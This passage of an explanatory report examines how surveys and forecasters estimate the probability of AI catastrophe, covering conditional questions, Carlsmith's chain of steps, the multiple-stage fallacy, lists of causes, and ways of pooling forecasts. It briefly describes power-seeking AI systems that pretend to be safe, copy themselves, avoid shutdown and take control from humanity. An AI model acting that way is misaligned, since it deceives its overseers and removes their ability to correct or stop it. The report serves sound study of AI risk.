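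| Correct conditional probability | Asked directly | Calculated by division |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 35% | 70% |
| 67% | 63% | 93% |
| 89% | 82% | 103% |

The students' direct answers were close to the truth. Dividing their estimate of how many shapes had both features by their estimate of how many had one gave results that were much too high, and in one case impossible, because they had overestimated the first number and often underestimated the second. They showed little sign of confusing the share of red shapes that were squares with the share of squares that were red.

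Another experiment was closer to a survey about AI because it was about events that might never happen. The researchers recruited 557 people online and gave them 12 pairs of events, such as NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. Each person answered only one kind of question about each pair. When asked directly how likely the second event was if the first happened, people gave an average probability of 45%. Dividing the estimated probability of both events by that of the first gave 91%. For five of the 12 pairs, people rated both events together as likelier than one of them alone, which is logically impossible.

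The researchers also asked for the probability that the first event would happen without the second. Adding this to the probability of both events should give the probability of the first. The average for the first event was 46% when people judged it alone, but 85% when the two parts were added. Dividing the probability of both events by the higher total lowered the conditional estimate to 50%, close to the direct answer. So people seem to overestimate the probability of any event described as a combination.

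If AI researchers do the same, asking for the chance that "HLMI is built and humanity goes extinct" will give too high an estimate. Asking for the chance of HLMI, then for the chance of extinction if it is built, and multiplying the two should work better, though multiplying a longer chain of conditional estimates has other problems. In the experiment on future events, multiplying the averages gives about 21%, less than half the 43% that people gave when asked directly about both events happening. Nobody knows yet which figure was more accurate for those events, but in the experiment with shapes, where there were correct answers, direct conditional judgements were more accurate.

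A direct conditional answer can still be wrong because people barely take the condition into account. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared supposing that something is true with learning that it is. Students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won or lost a particular state in the 1992 US presidential election. One group first saw the real result from another state, and a second group was told to suppose that result. A third group was given no other result.

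| Group | Average probability | Average squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the other result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the other result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Heard no other result | 51% | 0.29 |

Those who only supposed the result answered almost as if they had heard nothing. In two further experiments with cards, students who saw half of a card also guessed the hidden half more accurately than students who had to imagine seeing it. These experiments were small, with 20 people in each group, and unrelated to AI, but they suggest that conditional estimates may stay too close to unconditional ones. An expert who says her estimate of AI risk would rise by 2 points after a certain accident might raise it much more if the accident happened.

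### Two conditional questions from 2026

LEAP's spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence is about a capability, but its two-part design could also suit a question about catastrophe. Respondents gave a probability that it would happen, then a year in case it did. This avoided a problem in the survey on AI consciousness, where people had to name a year even if they thought it would never happen. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave the same median probability as the experts (80%) and a slightly earlier median year (2047 instead of 2050).

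The second answer is useful only if panelists kept the condition in mind. A straight line between the experts' conditional dates puts their unconditional 50% chance at around 2057. If a panelist who also thinks the chance reaches 50% in 2057 forgot the condition and gave that year as her answer, an analyst would multiply 50% by 80% and conclude that she sees only a 40% chance by then. She would look more doubtful than she is, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from her two answers.

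A survey at Harvard University added a condition to ESPAI's general question about catastrophe. Respondents were to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they chose from seven probability ranges instead of writing a number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers before and after a March 2026 talk and discussion on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

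These figures are many times higher than ESPAI's median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. Kestin and Soares note that the added condition may have raised the estimates, but they also note that the audience had chosen to attend, AI had advanced since 2023, and the answer format was different. Only two of the seven answer ranges were below 20%, and the middle one was labelled as roughly a coin flip, which may have encouraged higher answers.

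The condition alone is unlikely to account for the gap, and self-selection probably matters more. Someone who sees a 50% risk if companies proceed unimpeded, and no risk otherwise, would have an unconditional estimate of 5% only if they thought unimpeded development was 10% likely. Under the same assumption, the audience's mean would fall to ESPAI's 16.2% only if unimpeded development was about 32% likely. Most people who see a 50% risk would probably still see some risk with outside intervention, so these probabilities would have to be even lower. The survey team could have measured the effect of the condition by leaving it out for a random half of the audience.

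The rise after the event is easier to interpret, because the same people answered the same question twice. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. Social pressure could explain some of the rise, since everyone had just heard a speaker argue that AI is likely to kill them.

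### Conditional questions for people who disagree

Conditional questions can also show where a disagreement comes from. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

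The gap between the two groups comes almost entirely from what they think would happen after powerful AI arrives, rather than whether it will arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Even if every catastrophe required such AI, the risk given its arrival would be about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

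The answer seems to depend partly on timing and on what counts as a catastrophe. The institute also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The median estimate on this question was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

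The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would most change people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Each person judged how likely a "yes" was, and what their estimate would be after a "yes" or a "no". By the law of total probability, a coherent person's present estimate is the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each answer is. She may expect either answer to change her estimate, but the changes she expects must average to zero under the same weights.

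One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Suppose a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% thinks such a finding is 5% likely and would raise her estimate to 2% if it happened. Her estimates are coherent only if she would lower it to about 0.02% if it didn't. Suppose also that a concerned expert at 20% thinks the finding is 40% likely, and would move to 26% if it happened and 16% if it didn't. The finding would then widen the gap between them from about 20 points to 24, because the expert would move further than the sceptic, while its absence would narrow the gap to about 16.

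The institute calculated that resolving one of the best real cruxes would close the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. The two groups also mostly cared about different evidence. The concerned group's top cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their views about AI risk. The questions from these interviews were more informative than those from existing methods (p = 0.025).

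The expected changes may also be small partly because people were only imagining that the conditions had been met. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but expected real demonstrations of dangerous abilities to change their minds. If they resemble the students who guessed at election results, an actual demonstration would change their estimates more than they predicted. Most of the questions will have answers by 2030, and the institute could then ask the same people for new estimates and compare them with the ones they predicted.

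## Building an estimate from steps or from a list of causes

An interviewer can string several conditional questions together. Suppose a catastrophe requires X, then Y, then Z. Its probability is

P(X) × P(Y|X) × P(Z|X and Y),

so someone who finds the whole too hard to judge can estimate the parts and multiply them. In a chain like this, every step has to happen. In a list of causes, any one of them is enough. To combine a list, an analyst calculates the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtracts it from 100%. Three independent causes with a 10% chance each give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27%.

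A coherent person would give the same probability of catastrophe whether they estimated it from a chain of steps, from a list of causes, or directly. Critics of both methods suspect that real people don't, and that a chain of steps makes an event look too unlikely while a list of causes makes it look too likely.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written by a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against people's intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The chain concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.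 They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the chain assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
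| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure how to think about the third step. An AI system might look attractive because it is pretending to be safe, but he considered that a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be watching for. At the fifth step, he saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) and the end of human control.

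He was unsure of the total. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and using low or high values for every step gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the steps can produce an increase of that size. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the total.

In an appendix, he tried the argument in other forms. With only three steps, his answers were 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. When he listed the ways the argument could fail, he arrived at a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. This is a weak test of whether the number of steps matters, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

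### How other people answered the steps

Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own overall estimates, which ranged from the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77% from Nate Soares. Nine of them also gave estimates for all six steps. For eight of the nine, the product of the steps is within a percentage point of the overall estimate, perhaps only because they got that estimate by multiplying. The exception was the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. His steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had doubts about the method, and may also have counted catastrophes that the six steps leave out.

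The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, first individually and then as a team. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their final medians from May 2023. These were 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three steps, all higher than Carlsmith's own estimates, and 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three, all much lower. The six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median for the overall probability was 1%.

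This fivefold gap could arise even if every superforecaster was coherent, because when people disagree about several steps, the median of their totals can differ from the product of their medians. But critics of chains would expect a gap in this direction. It also resembles the result of the earlier experiment on future events, in which multiplying the parts gave less than half of people's direct answer.

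The superforecasters also answered a shorter chain of questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of it escaping control and causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The later deadline could explain why this is higher than their 1% estimate for 2070, so we can't tell whether the shorter chain affected the result.

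### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, argued in a 2016 Facebook post that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Once Trump had survived four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

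The example is less damning than it first appears. As *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, a low forecast in 2015 might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's mistake was more likely in the last two stages, where he needed to imagine that Trump had already won four times. If he had given those two stages a joint probability of 74% from the start, his total would have been 4.6% instead of 1.6%, which is nearly three times as high but still a confident prediction that Trump would lose.

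Yudkowsky blames three habits. People multiply probabilities that don't fully account for the earlier stages. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate by more than it should.

The election experiment gives some support for the first of these, since students hardly adjusted their estimates for a result they only supposed. An invented example shows how much this could matter in a chain of steps. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of five steps towards catastrophe is 95% likely, and if not, each is only 20% likely.

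| Step | Judged on its own | Judged after all earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 58% | 82% |
| 3 | 58% | 92% |
| 4 | 58% | 94% |
| 5 | 58% | 95% |
| Product | 6% | 39% |

Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next step more likely. If the expert ignores this evidence, her overall estimate is about a sixth of what her own beliefs imply.

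Yudkowsky's point about other routes applies to Carlsmith's chain, as Carlsmith acknowledges. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. The product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He thought the missing routes would add only a percentage point or two.

People's tendency to avoid extreme probabilities is a less reliable objection, because it can lower or raise the total depending on the true values. Someone who should give six steps 90% each, for a total of 53%, will get only 26% if she reports 80% for each. But if she should give each step 20% and reports 30%, her total will be about 11 times too high. Some people also give extreme answers. The superforecasters put only 5% on the fifth step, and Thorstad put 0.1% on the third. Their low totals come mostly from a few steps they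 considered very unlikely, rather than from many middling answers.

### Breaking up survival instead

Soares (2021) reviewed Carlsmith's report using its three-step version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the steps probabilities of about 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was a bit low, partly because he had probably not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy.

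Soares (2022) also objects to Carlsmith's approach because he thinks catastrophe is the default and survival needs many things to go right. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he puts the chance of ruin within present lifetimes above 90%. He says that to avoid ruin, humanity needs a way of deploying advanced AI that prevents others from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations able to handle the deployment safely. He thinks failure in any one of these areas is enough for ruin, and his estimate doesn't include deliberate misuse.

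An estimate could depend heavily on whether the forecaster breaks catastrophe or survival into steps. Suppose she tends to give about 80% to any step that sounds plausible. If she splits catastrophe into five steps, she gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 33%. If she splits survival into five steps instead, survival gets 33% and catastrophe gets 67%. She would have to give each survival step about 92% to bring catastrophe back down to 33%.

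The two results need not contradict each other. A chain of steps towards catastrophe counts as safe every future in which a step fails, so it gives a lower bound if catastrophe could happen in other ways. A chain of requirements for survival counts as a catastrophe every future in which a requirement fails, so it gives an upper bound if humanity could recover from some of those failures. Someone could reasonably accept both calculations and conclude that the risk is between 33% and 67%.

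Carlsmith and Soares therefore disagree about the world as well as about arithmetic, including about what would happen after a partial failure. Carlsmith expects serious accidents to often lead to recalls, regulation or international agreements, and thinks these might be enough. Soares expects institutions to be much less competent. Neither way of dividing up the problem can show which of them is right.

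### In defence of chains

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He admitted that his first version had so many catch-all categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure "for other reasons", a flaw he later corrected.

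Kaufman accepts that it is hard to imagine properly that several surprising things have already happened, but he defends chains because they make people think about each step, which guards against the usual optimism about plans. He adds that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that first identified superforecasters, used chains all the time.

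The comparison with sales is limited because a company can measure what share of visitors put something in their basket and what share of those go on to pay, but nobody can measure how often misaligned AI systems go from causing a trillion dollars of damage to taking over the world. Another commenter raised a problem with Kaufman's own chain of about 30 steps. If the early steps went well, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would change nearly all the later probabilities.

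But asking a single question doesn't remove these difficulties. As Carlsmith argues, it can hide how many things have to happen, and some outcomes do require many conditions. Someone who estimates the total probability directly still has to account for every step, but nobody else can see whether they did.

Chains also help locate disagreement. The first three steps multiply to 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters thought the world was twice as likely to reach the point where dangerous systems are tempting to deploy. For the last three steps, he gets 25% and they get 0.5%. Almost all of the disagreement is therefore about whether such systems would do great harm, whether people would stop them, and whether a loss of human power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the last of these partly an ethical question, which he says made him less inclined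 to defer to the superforecasters on it.

### Why lists of causes raise estimates

Lists of causes have the opposite problem. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, TFD argues that if people overestimate the probability of each cause in a list, the combined probability will be much too high. TFD adds that few people do the calculation. More often, someone says that AI could go wrong in many ways and leaves the reader to conclude that one of them will probably happen.

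Psychologists have a theory that predicts such overestimates. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. A description has more support if it brings more evidence to mind. When someone compares two possibilities, A and B, the probability they give to A is

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. "Natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same deaths, but the longer description reminds people of more of them and so has more support. Judging the parts separately can raise the total further. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. On average, the students gave a 58% chance to a death being from natural causes. When the question was about the parts, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33%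 to other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

A list of causes can also mislead by leaving some out. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure, to estimate how likely a system is to break down. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people fault trees for a car that won't start. People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a tree without three of the main branches, including faults in the ignition and the starting system. They should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems" to cover the missing branches, but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for what was missing. In another version, when one branch was split into two, people attributed more failures to the two combined.

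The two effects can push an estimate of AI risk in different directions. When respondents judge each cause separately, the probabilities can add up to too much. But if the list is incomplete, respondents may give too little probability to the causes it leaves out. Naming a cause may already have affected answers to ESPAI's question about losing control of AI.

### Twenty-four risks in the Delphi study

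In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks one at a time. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It covered 24 risks, but each expert rated only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

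The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of turning out catastrophic if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

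In this study, catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy and privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, would have qualified. The results are therefore not estimates of human extinction or anything close to it. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of these tournaments counted only events that kill at least 800 million people.

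The experts gave a figure for each of the 18 risks but did not estimate the combined chance of a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that it is high. If we know only that each risk is just over 10%, the combined chance depends on how much the risks overlap.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| They all turn catastrophic in the same futures | Just over 10% |
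| They share a cause with a 20% chance, which gives each a 50% chance, and none happens without it | About 20% |
| They are independent | More than 85% |
| They tend to happen in different futures | Up to 100% |

The published figures narrow the range slightly. The combined chance must be at least 21.5%, because that is the figure for the most likely single risk. With independence, the five figures that the study lists in its table of the most severe risks would raise the total above 90%. (These calculations treat the panel's averages as one person's beliefs, although different experts rated different risks.)

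The assumption that the risks are independent is hard to defend. Saeri and colleagues say that the categories overlap, and that an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competition between developers, another of the 18 risks, would make several of the others more likely, and fast progress in AI probably would too. The combined figure implied by the experts' beliefs is probably well below 85%, but the data can't show how far below.

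The individual figures may also be too high. An even split over the five levels would give catastrophe a 20% chance. By the earlier formula, an expert who believes the chance is 1% but gives half the weight to an even split would answer 10.5%. Such a small exaggeration matters more when an analyst combines the answers. Eighteen independent risks of 1% each give about a 17% chance that at least one occurs, whereas 18 risks of 10% give about 85%. The experts also chose which risks to rate, and may have chosen the ones that worried them most.

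The study could still serve its main purpose, which was to rank the risks, because the order could be right even if the answer format raised all the figures by similar amounts. But the ranking also depends on how the risks are divided into categories. According to support theory, splitting weapons and cyberattacks into two risks could produce two figures that add up to more than the original, even though neither risk would rank as highly.

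### All tasks or all occupations

ESPAI may show the same problem with dates. The survey asked about HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116. The gap was wider in 2022, when the years were 2060 and 2164.

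If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI, but the forecasts put it about 70 years later.

Asking about the parts first may have caused this. Before they gave a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and many chose jobs in computing and mathematics, science or healthcare. After thinking about the hardest cases one by one, they may have found it less plausible that machines would soon master them all. The HLMI question mentioned "every task" but didn't ask anyone to think of a difficult one. The question about occupations is like a chain of steps, because a single job that machines can't do is enough to delay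 full automation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but they offer several other possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some may have allowed for a war or another disaster when they answered about occupations. Respondents may have thought that occupations involve physical work but that tasks don't. They may also have given the date when employers would actually replace people, although both questions asked only when automation would be feasible. The wording and the order of the questions changed together, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

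## Combining estimates that come from different questions

The best-known result of the 2023 ESPAI survey is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, although no question mentioned that year. Grace and colleagues calculated it from the answers of 1,714 researchers, each of whom gave three points on a cumulative distribution. Some researchers gave years for fixed probabilities and others gave probabilities for fixed years, and both groups counted equally. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the heights of all the curves at each year to get a single curve, which crosses 50% in 2047.

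### From three answers to a curve

The fitted curves are gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, so the team chose the curve that minimised the squared differences in probability. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and judged that this rule fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. One respondent put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The rule treats this as a miss of about ten percentage points, but the fitted curve reduces the chance that the event takes longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in 5,000.

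Adamczewski tried other families of curves, including flexible ones that pass through all three points. The average curve hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The gamma family would suit estimates of catastrophe less well because its curves always climb to 100%. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ever causes extinction needs a curve that flattens out at 5%.

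The raw answers already differ between the two forms of the question. Among researchers who gave years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. Among those who gave probabilities, the medians were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. For retail salespeople, the median view in one group was a 50% chance of automation by 2043, a later date than about 85% of the answers in the other group.

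### What moves the headline date

Adamczewski also replaced the mean of the curves with their median, and pooled the answers to the question about HLMI with those to the question about automating every occupation, giving the two questions equal weight. The table shows the year in which each resulting curve reaches each of three probabilities.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
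| All occupations only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations is Adamczewski's recalculation. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

Pooling the questions explains most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski used the new methods but kept the questions apart, the 50% dates stayed close to the published ones. The averaging rule matters more at the ends of the curve. The pooled 80% date of 2103 is earlier than either original date, which could not happen if he had averaged the two original curves. Using the median must be the cause, since the choice of curve makes little difference.

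The median has this effect because opinion is polarised. For the automation of every occupation by 2080 and 2100, many researchers' curves are near 0% and many others are near 100%. The mean stays between the two clusters, but the median moves quickly from one to the other as the majority shifts. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the group look more certain than it is.

Analysts can average either the probabilities experts give for a fixed year or the years they give for a fixed probability. With means, the two methods can produce very different results. The raw mean for a 50% chance of HLMI is 1,310 years, because a few very distant dates pull it up. The median gives the same curve either way, which is why Adamczewski chose it, though with "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean of probabilities.

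He argues that the estimates for tasks and occupations should be pooled because readers will remember only one number. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the survey, six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. But the pooled date is useful only if the two questions describe the same event, and even then they need not be weighted equally. Someone who thinks that only occupations include physical work should keep the dates separate.

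### Converting between time horizons

Estimates of catastrophe come with different time limits, such as ten years, 2100 or a century. One way to compare them is through a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses hazard rates to model rules for slowing AI development. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of

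P = 1 − exp(−H).

The term exp(−H) is the probability of getting through the period safely. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. Rearranging the formula gives H = −ln(1 − P), so a 75% probability of catastrophe requires a total hazard of 1.386.

If the hazard is constant, we can convert any estimate to another time horizon. Hubinger gave a minimum risk of 10% within ten years, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.0105 a year and a risk of about 4% by the end of 2030.

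The same formula shows how the timing gap in ESPAI could affect an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose that HLMI arrives at a constant hazard and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would follow immediately. The fitted curves put the 50% date 17 years away for researchers who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Since P reaches 50% when H is 0.693, the yearly hazard of HLMI is 0.693 ÷ 17, or 0.041, for the first group and 0.693 ÷ 34, or 0.020, for the second.

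| Horizon | Risk if the 50% date is 17 years away | Risk if it is 34 years away | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| 20 years | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.7 |
| 50 years | 8.7% | 6.4% | 1.4 |
| 100 years | 9.8% | 8.7% | 1.1 |

The form of the timing question nearly doubles the risk over five years but makes little difference over a century, because HLMI will probably have arrived by then according to the answers to either form. The raw medians for 20 years give similar results without assuming a constant hazard. The median chance of HLMI is 50% with one form and 30% with the other, so the risk would be 5% or 3%.

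The gap closes only because HLMI in the example is equally dangerous whenever it comes. Early HLMI might be more dangerous, since people would have less time to prepare. If the risk were 15% for HLMI within 20 years and 5% after that, the gap would be permanent, with an eventual risk of 10.6% for the earlier 50% date and 8.3% for the later one.

### When a constant hazard misleads

The invented expert gives extinction a 19% chance by the end of 2029, a 41% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance of ever happening. An analyst who extended her three-year figure at a constant hazard would get 81% by 2050, and a risk that approaches 100% over time. The hazard she expects falls because much of her near-term risk comes from futures with no regulation or slowdown, and each safe year makes it less likely that she is in one of those futures.

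ESPAI's median answers don't imply a constant hazard of HLMI either. Among researchers who gave years, the implied hazard is about 0.02 a year for the first five years, 0.04 for the next 15 and 0.05 for the 30 after that. Among those who gave probabilities, it rises from about 0.01 a year in the first decade to 0.025 in the second, then falls to 0.017. The curves from the two question forms therefore differ in shape as well as position, although calculating these hazards means treating each group's medians as one person's beliefs.

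The type of danger also matters when converting a forecast to a different time span. Gan distinguishes state hazard, which builds up for as long as a system of a given ability is in use, from step hazard, which builds up with each advance in ability, however long the advance takes. Suppose the remaining advances towards HLMI carry a total step hazard of 0.2. The risk is then 18% whether they take two years or ten. Someone who converted an 18% two-year forecast into a hazard of 0.1 a year and applied that rate to ten years would wrongly get 63%.

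### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

Once all the estimates have the same event and horizon, common ways to combine them are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% means odds of one to nine. For five people, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of their odds, which is then converted back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this amounts to taking an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds.

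Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 15.2% | 5% | 3.7% |
| The lowest is 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.5% |
| The lowest is 0% | 15.2% | 5% | 0% |
| The highest is 90% instead of 60% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

The mean barely changes if the most sceptical expert puts the risk at one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand, but a single worried expert can raise it a great deal. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero regardless of the other answers. The median stays the same if the lowest answer becomes lower or the highest becomes higher.

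Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean on the ESPAI timing data because many respondents gave 0% or 100%. He tried replacing those extreme values and found that the ordinary mean behaved roughly like a geometric mean with every probability limited to between 10% and 90%. Those limits would make no sense for extinction, because about half or more of the respondents gave an answer below 10%.

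None of these rules is right in every case. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when different rules give the correct probability. For two reports of 30% and 80%, the rules they consider give results from 55% to 86%. The mean is correct when only one of two sources or interpretations applies and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The geometric mean suits reports that repeat the same evidence, since multiplying their odds would count that evidence twice. But if two people began with the same view and then saw independent evidence, an analyst should multiply their odds and correct for the shared starting point.

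That correction can make a large difference for a rare event. Suppose two experts both say 10%. If they both started at 1% and independent evidence raised each of them to 10%, their combined estimate should be 55%. If they both started at 50% and independent evidence lowered each of them to 10%, it should be 1.2%. All three rules in the table would give 10% in either case. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so their evidence is far from independent, but we can't tell from their answers alone how much of it they share.

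According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, the plain mean often beats more elaborate rules because those rules fit past data too closely. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combined repeated forecasts by AI systems, found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. However, *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) cites a proof that if several forecasters are each well calibrated but disagree, any weighted average of their probabilities is badly calibrated. There are no past outcomes for testing these methods on AI catastrophe, so an analyst should at least publish the mean and the median together, with the spread of answers.

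### Biases that survive averaging

Averaging reduces errors that point in different directions. In ESPAI's general question about catastrophe, answers from 1,321 people had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the standard error of the mean was 0.6 points. A survey ten times as large would cut this to 0.2. But if the wording pushed everyone's answer up by five points, the mean would be five points too high in both surveys.

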